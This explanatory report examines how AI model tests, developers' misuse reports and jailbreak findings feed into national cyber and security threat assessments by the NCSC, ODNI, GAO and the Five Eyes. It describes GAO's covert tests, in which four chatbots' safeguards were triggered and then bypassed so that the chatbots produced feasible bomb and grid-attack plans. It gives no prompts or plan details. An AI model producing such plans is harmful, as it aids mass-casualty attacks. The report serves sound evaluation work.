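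*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal from November, lists the lack of a "common measuring stick" as the first problem to solve. It would have NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. They would publish the levels within six months and test them against real incidents. This approach follows the government's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories.

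These levels would rate AI models rather than jailbreaks. Officials need both ratings, because the same jailbreak matters more on a model that could help build a weapon than on one that couldn't. With published hazard levels, officials could have compared Fable 5's underlying model with GPT-5.5 before anyone reported a jailbreak. They would still have needed a severity rating to judge how much of the model's ability Amazon's technique exposed.

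## How test findings enter national threat assessments

Even if everyone agreed on how severe a jailbreak was, officials would still have to judge how likely anyone was to use it against their country. Governments do this in threat assessments, which estimate how likely and how serious a danger is. The US intelligence agencies publish an Annual Threat Assessment, and the Department of Homeland Security publishes a Homeland Threat Assessment. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, assesses threats to computer systems.

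### Intent, capability and opportunity

Analysts commonly divide a threat into intent, capability and opportunity. For an attack on a country's water pumps, they might ask the following questions.

| | Question | Usual evidence | What a model test adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone want to attack the pumps? | Intelligence, arrests, past attacks | Almost nothing |
| Capability | Do they have the skill and tools? | Captured tools, past attacks, tests | How much a model could help them |
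| Opportunity | Can they reach any pumps? | Inspections, scans, incident reports | Something, if the test uses the real systems |

A jailbreak test mainly informs the judgement about capability, because it can't show whether any attacker exists. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the NCSC's annual review, says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change the intent of hostile actors but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

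Evidence of intent has to come from sources other than model tests. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blames hostile states for three quarters of such attacks. Developers' misuse reports can help too. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) mentions a case that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which users in Yemen tried and failed to use its model to build missiles, an aim that no test of the model could have revealed.

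A test can inform the judgement about opportunity if the testers point the model at real systems. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7, says that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies did this with Mythos and that the model found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computers. The public knows of the exercise only through an unnamed official.

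### Probability and confidence

The NCSC's assessment team expresses its judgements in fixed terms, each standing for a range of probabilities. The NCSC's assessment of AI and cyber threats up to 2027 uses these terms, for example. The judgements below come from that assessment, the 2026 annual review and RUSI's account.

| Term | Probability | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% or more | AI will continue to make parts of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient |
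| Highly likely | 80–90% | AI will increase hostile actors' speed, scale and efficiency |
| Likely | 55–75% | By 2028, attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | AI will fundamentally change hostile actors' goals |

Confidence describes how good the evidence is, which is different from how probable an event is. An analyst can think an attack likely from a single weak source, so intelligence agencies often state their confidence separately, as low, moderate or high.

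Test results don't translate directly into these terms. UK AISI found in May that Claude Mythos Preview could complete one practice network in six of ten attempts. This 60% success rate falls within the range for "likely", but it applies to one network under one set of testing conditions. An assessment has to estimate what will happen across thousands of real networks, most of which nobody will ever attack with that model.

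### Evidence behind the 2026 warnings

The NCSC's latest formal assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, looks ahead to 2028. The team that produced it combines classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources. "Industry knowledge" could mean a developer's test results, its misuse reports or what a security firm has seen on clients' networks. The description covers the team's work as a whole, so a reader can't tell which judgement would change if one company's data turned out to be wrong.

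Other official statements from 2026 give more away about their evidence.

| Statement | Evidence | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes warning, 22 June | Intrusions in which attackers used AI | Unstated |
| NCSC chief's warning, 3 November | Number of flaws that software makers were fixing | Published industry figures |
| GAO report, public on 18 November | Covert tests of four chatbots | Government test |
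| NCSC warning, 24 November | Incidents that organisations had reported | Victims' reports |
| NCSC post, 1 December | A UK AISI test that two models solved | Government test |

The NCSC may have consulted developers for any of its three statements, but it based none of them mainly on a developer's own tests or misuse reports.

The warning of 24 November is the most useful of these for judging what developers' data leaves out. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a rise in AI-driven attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", software that security testers originally built to run attacks with AI agents. Attackers were combining these frameworks with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. One framework, Artex,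 was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission.

A developer would have trouble seeing most of this, because it can't monitor a downloaded model and a reseller's traffic may look like a single customer's. The NCSC added that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no new capability. The rise came from attackers doing familiar things faster, more cheaply and more persistently, so tests of what the best models can do would not have revealed it.

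Intelligence agencies do some of their testing in secret. According to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the NSA carried out a classified review of AI models in November 2024 and found security concerns with xAI's Grok that it did not find with other models, including Claude. The findings made some parts of the Pentagon wary of Grok. xAI's other customers and the public would not have known about the review without a leak.

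### The American assessment

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, presented the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment to the Senate in March. In its opening statement, ODNI (2026) described the report as the whole intelligence community's assessment and said it follows a set structure of policy priorities. Its coverage therefore depends partly on what the administration considers important.

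The US intelligence threat assessment discusses AI throughout. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the assessment covers AI's use in combat and its importance for economic competition but leaves out disinformation. Developers had already published a lot about disinformation. OpenAI's February report, for instance, described a Chinese influence operator who used several companies' models.

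The agencies may have considered AI-written propaganda a minor threat, which would fit OpenAI's view that no campaign it had reported was high-impact. Or they may have left it out because it was not a political priority. Readers can't tell from the omission which explanation is correct, so a developer's finding that is missing from a national assessment shouldn't count as one that analysts examined and rejected.

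### Reviews that pool many results

Officials can also draw on publications that summarise test results and related research. UK AISI publishes reports on trends in the models it has tested. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by independent experts with advisers from about 30 countries, covers research from universities, governments and developers. Such a review can show where results conflict, and officials who use it don't have to rely on one company's launch announcement.

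A review doesn't add new evidence. If an agency cites both a developer's published test score and a review that repeats it, the agency still has only one score. UK AISI's tests are more valuable here because the institute runs them itself, although it depends on developers for access.

### From software updates to a national warning

On 3 November, Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents". *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials pointed to a sharp rise in the number of vulnerabilities software makers were finding. Horne cited large technology companies that fixed hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the volunteers and companies that develop the Linux kernel, who had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

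| Step | Claim | Qualification lost |
|---|---|---|
| Software makers' updates | A company fixed hundreds of flaws at once | – |
| Officials' interpretation | The surge is evidence that AI is transforming cyber operations | People and older tools found some of the flaws |
| Horne's explanation | People can now find and exploit flaws at a scale "once unimaginable" | The makers found these flaws and fixed them; officials had not seen exploitation rise to match |
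| Horne's warning | There is a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise | The yardstick has no such term, so the probability is unclear |
| Headline | The UK "faces" an unprecedented rise | The rise was only a prospect |

Some qualifications remained. Martin's article states that experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation, and Horne acknowledged that AI helps people fix flaws as well as find them. But someone who saw only the headline could not tell that the evidence was a count of repairs.

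The largest inference is from flaws that software makers found to flaws that attackers will exploit. Makers can read their own source code, and some had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, while most attackers had neither. The number of flaws also depends on what a project calls a vulnerability and whether anyone has confirmed the flaws, as with Anthropic's figures for open-source software.

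Still, the step isn't unreasonable. When a company releases an update, attackers can compare it with the old version to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. More updates mean more chances to attack organisations that are slow to install them. This supports a warning that organisations should install updates faster, but gives much less support to a forecast of how many attacks there will be.

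### GAO's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates the federal government's work on behalf of Congress. Senator Maggie Hassan asked it to study malicious uses of AI, and in spring 2026 its investigators attacked four chatbots without the companies' help. GAO's report, *Artificial Intelligence*, is dated 16 October 2026 but became public on 18 November.

After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It then selected ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most popular platforms as of April according to usage figures. Investigators randomly assigned each platform a scenario and a letter from A to D, and used the letter in place of the platform's name when presenting the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and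 Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

| | Platforms A and B | Platforms C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Bomb in a vehicle | Attack on the grid, one with a drone and one with firearms |
| Target | A named place in a major city | Named electrical substations |
| Timing | Exact date and time | None from one platform, a season from the other |
| Time to produce the plan | Less than 12 hours each | Less than 12 hours each |
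| Safeguards | Triggered, then bypassed | Triggered, then bypassed |

The platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around these defences with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad. GAO found that the information wasn't new, but the platforms had turned it into workable plans within hours. GAO thinks this would otherwise take weeks or months.

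*GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), The Stochastic Parrot's machine-written comparison of news coverage, reports that GAO tested each platform only once and that its sample wasn't statistically significant. One success shows that an attack can work but not how often. Four successes out of four are more informative. Here, one effort means up to 12 hours of persistent work by trained investigators. If each platform had resisted 80% of such efforts, all four efforts would have succeeded only about once in 625 times (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016), so luck is a poor explanation for the overall result. A less skilled or less patient person might do much worse.

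The design doesn't allow a comparison between companies. Each platform received one scenario, so a difference between two results could come from the model or from the task, and GAO didn't reveal which platform produced which plan. This makes sense for a report to Congress about whether popular chatbots are open to abuse, but is less useful to a business that wants to choose the safest one.

GAO's estimate of the time saved is also hard to evaluate. Investigators could measure it by giving the same task to people with only a search engine and a library. If this group needed three weeks, the chatbots would have saved the attacker most of that time. The result would be much less alarming if the group needed two days.

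### What covert testing reveals

When a company knows about a test in advance, it may supply a special version of the model, or switch off account bans as OpenAI did for UK AISI. GAO used the public products with their ordinary defences running, so it could find out what a customer could get from them, including whether suspending an account stopped the attack. Its investigators also did not need anyone's consent to report their findings to Congress.

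This approach also limited what the investigators could learn. GAO could measure only what got past a model's safeguards, while an institute given a model without safeguards can measure its full abilities. The investigators also could not see whether a company's staff had noticed them or would have called the police. In a real plot, a suspended account might lead to a visit from detectives. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI, by its own count, made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026.

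According to ABC News, GAO shared its findings with the companies only when they asked, and all four said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. By the time the public read about the tests, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and two updates to it. A developer that had received the prompts in April could have fixed the weaknesses before those releases. GAO removed specific results and information about the models from the public report to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't check whether the same techniques still work.

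The findings lost some of their qualifications even within GAO's summary. In the detailed part, GAO wrote that the platforms produced "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor". In the short version at the top, it wrote that they produced "verified, feasible attacks that would cause harm", which changes information into attacks and "could" into "would". Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, told reporters that the safeguards "failed", while GAO's written findings record that they were triggered first. Both descriptions are accurate, but somebody who hears only "failed" won't know that the platforms had suspended accounts.

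### From "a model can" to "the country faces"

Walsh also called misuse of AI "a growing risk to our nation". GAO's tests showed that a risk existed in spring 2026, but not that it was growing. Showing growth would take at least two rounds of tests, or other evidence about attackers. Some evidence about attackers comes from Florida and Canada, where authorities have said that gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings, according to ABC News. Those cases show intent to kill with AI's help, though neither involved a bomb or the electrical grid.

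An example with invented numbers illustrates the missing steps. Suppose 40 groups want to damage a country's water supply. Four of them can already find a usable weakness in the programs that control pumps, and a jailbreak of the fictional model Heron would raise this to twelve. If a quarter of the capable groups can also reach a pump over the internet, the number able to attack rises from one to three. If waterworks then disconnect two thirds of the exposed pumps, so that only one in twelve capable groups can reach a pump, the number able to attack falls back to one, even though the jailbreak helps attackers as much as before.

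The researcher who tested Heron found two weaknesses that older models had missed, but her result doesn't include any of the numbers above. Intelligence officers would have to estimate how many groups want to attack, and engineers would have to count the exposed pumps. Even the rise from four groups to twelve depends on how skilled each group is and whether it has access to Heron. An official who concludes from the test that the threat has tripled has guessed at all of this, perhaps without noticing.

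Test conditions can also make the threat look larger or smaller than it is. A practice network may have no staff to notice an intruder, an AI agent risks nothing by failing, and designers plant weaknesses in many practice networks so that the task has a solution. These conditions can make an attack easier than it would be in reality. But tests can also understate the threat, because real attackers can spend months on one target and combine several models with human skill.

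The results from UK AISI's hardest range remove the last of these doubts. The range has no planted flaw, and two models solved it in late 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* adds that one model broke in on every run. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". That is a cautious description of what the test measured, and the result is strong evidence that well-protected systems are less safe than they were.

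NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* went further, arguing that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". A small bakery probably has more to fear from a stolen password than from a model that can defeat a hardened network. But the advice that followed was to expose less to the internet and install updates faster, which costs little and would help even if the threat turned out smaller than expected. Officials can reasonably give such advice on weaker evidence than they would need to ban a product.

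### Circular sourcing

Several reports of a danger are more convincing than one, unless they all trace back to the same source, a problem intelligence analysts call circular sourcing. Suppose Heron's developer announces that criminals have used the model against waterworks. A newspaper reports it, a think tank cites the newspaper, and an agency cites the think tank. The developer then mentions in its next report that the agency shares its concern. The case now appears in five documents, but only the developer has seen any evidence.

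Secrecy makes circular reporting hard to detect. If an agency doesn't reveal its sources, a developer may believe that the agency has its own evidence when it is relying on the developer's. Anthropic's 2025 report on the espionage group GTG-1002 carried this risk, because most outsiders who discussed the case had no evidence except Anthropic's account. The risk was smaller with the later Russian campaign against hotel WiFi users, which Microsoft and Anthropic each described from their own data.

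Joint warnings from several governments also need to be checked for shared evidence. On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, published a joint warning about AI. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), the agencies judged that advanced models were likely to increase cyber risk for businesses and governments over the coming months. Each country may have contributed its own evidence, or four may have relied mainly on the fifth, so a Canadian or Australian minister can't assume that all five investigated separately.

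Paraphrases of the warning also differ in how certain they sound. In the law firm's summary, AI is "expected to reshape" attack and defence. Martin wrote in September that AI "could transform" both (*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026), and in November that the alliance had said it "would fundamentally transform" them. The changes in wording are small, but on the NCSC's yardstick the gap between "could" and "would" might be 50 percentage points or more.

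### Why companies might exaggerate, and why agencies use their data

A developer can gain from making its model sound dangerous, because this advertises the model's abilities, helps sell access to defenders and supports rules that smaller competitors may struggle to meet. It can also gain from making the model sound safe, since officials might otherwise restrict it. They restricted Fable 5 in June without publishing a written threat assessment. In April, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as too dangerous for general release, and in June it argued that the jailbreak of Fable 5 gave attackers nothing new. The claims concerned different things and both may have been right, but each also suited the company at the time.

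It therefore helps an analyst to ask whether a particular statement went against the company's interests, because simply marking every company's claims up or down can't correct for bias. Anthropic's admission that Claude had given the GTG-1002 attackers passwords that didn't work deserves more trust than its estimate of how much of the work Claude did, because the admission made both the attack and the model look less impressive.

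Agencies still have good reasons to use company data. The NCSC says it works closely with industry to get expert input for its assessments. Some questions can be answered only by developers, because only they can see what people ask their models, and privacy law limits how far a democratic government can look. Developers also test models months before attackers can use them, which gives officials a chance to warn people early. If an agency waited for independent confirmation of everything, many of its warnings would come after the attacks.

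The agency can reduce the risk by combining sources that are likely to be wrong in different ways. A developer's report doesn't cover attacks that use downloaded models, but victims may report them. Victims rarely know which model the attacker used, but the developer might. An assessment could also label each important judgement with the kind of evidence behind it and the date, for example "mainly government tests of models released before June". The labels would reveal very little to an attacker and would help readers see which judgements to revisit when a new model came out.

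### How quickly the judgements age

In January 2024, NCSC analysts judged that more sophisticated uses of AI in cyber operations were highly likely to be restricted to groups with, among other things, access to good training data. Their assessment covered the next two years, and nothing in the later record shows it was wrong. But an organisation that still relied on it in autumn 2026 would have been badly prepared for attackers using cheap open models and free software.

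The intervals have since become much shorter. In June, the Five Eyes warned that the timeline was months, not years. Martin reported in late September that no comparable rise in cyberattacks had yet appeared, and on 3 November that experts still saw no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced the marked rise, which it dated to September. The statements don't necessarily conflict, because victims take time to discover and report attacks. The November attacks also used familiar weaknesses, whereas the rise that experts had not seen was in exploitation of the many flaws software makers had just found.

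According to fromIT, by December the NCSC considered any organisation's cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. Many governments publish their main threat assessments once a year. These assessments can still reliably describe who wants to attack a country, since AI has done little to change that. But their statements about what attackers can do with AI may need correcting before the next edition, and agencies would need recent test results to correct them.
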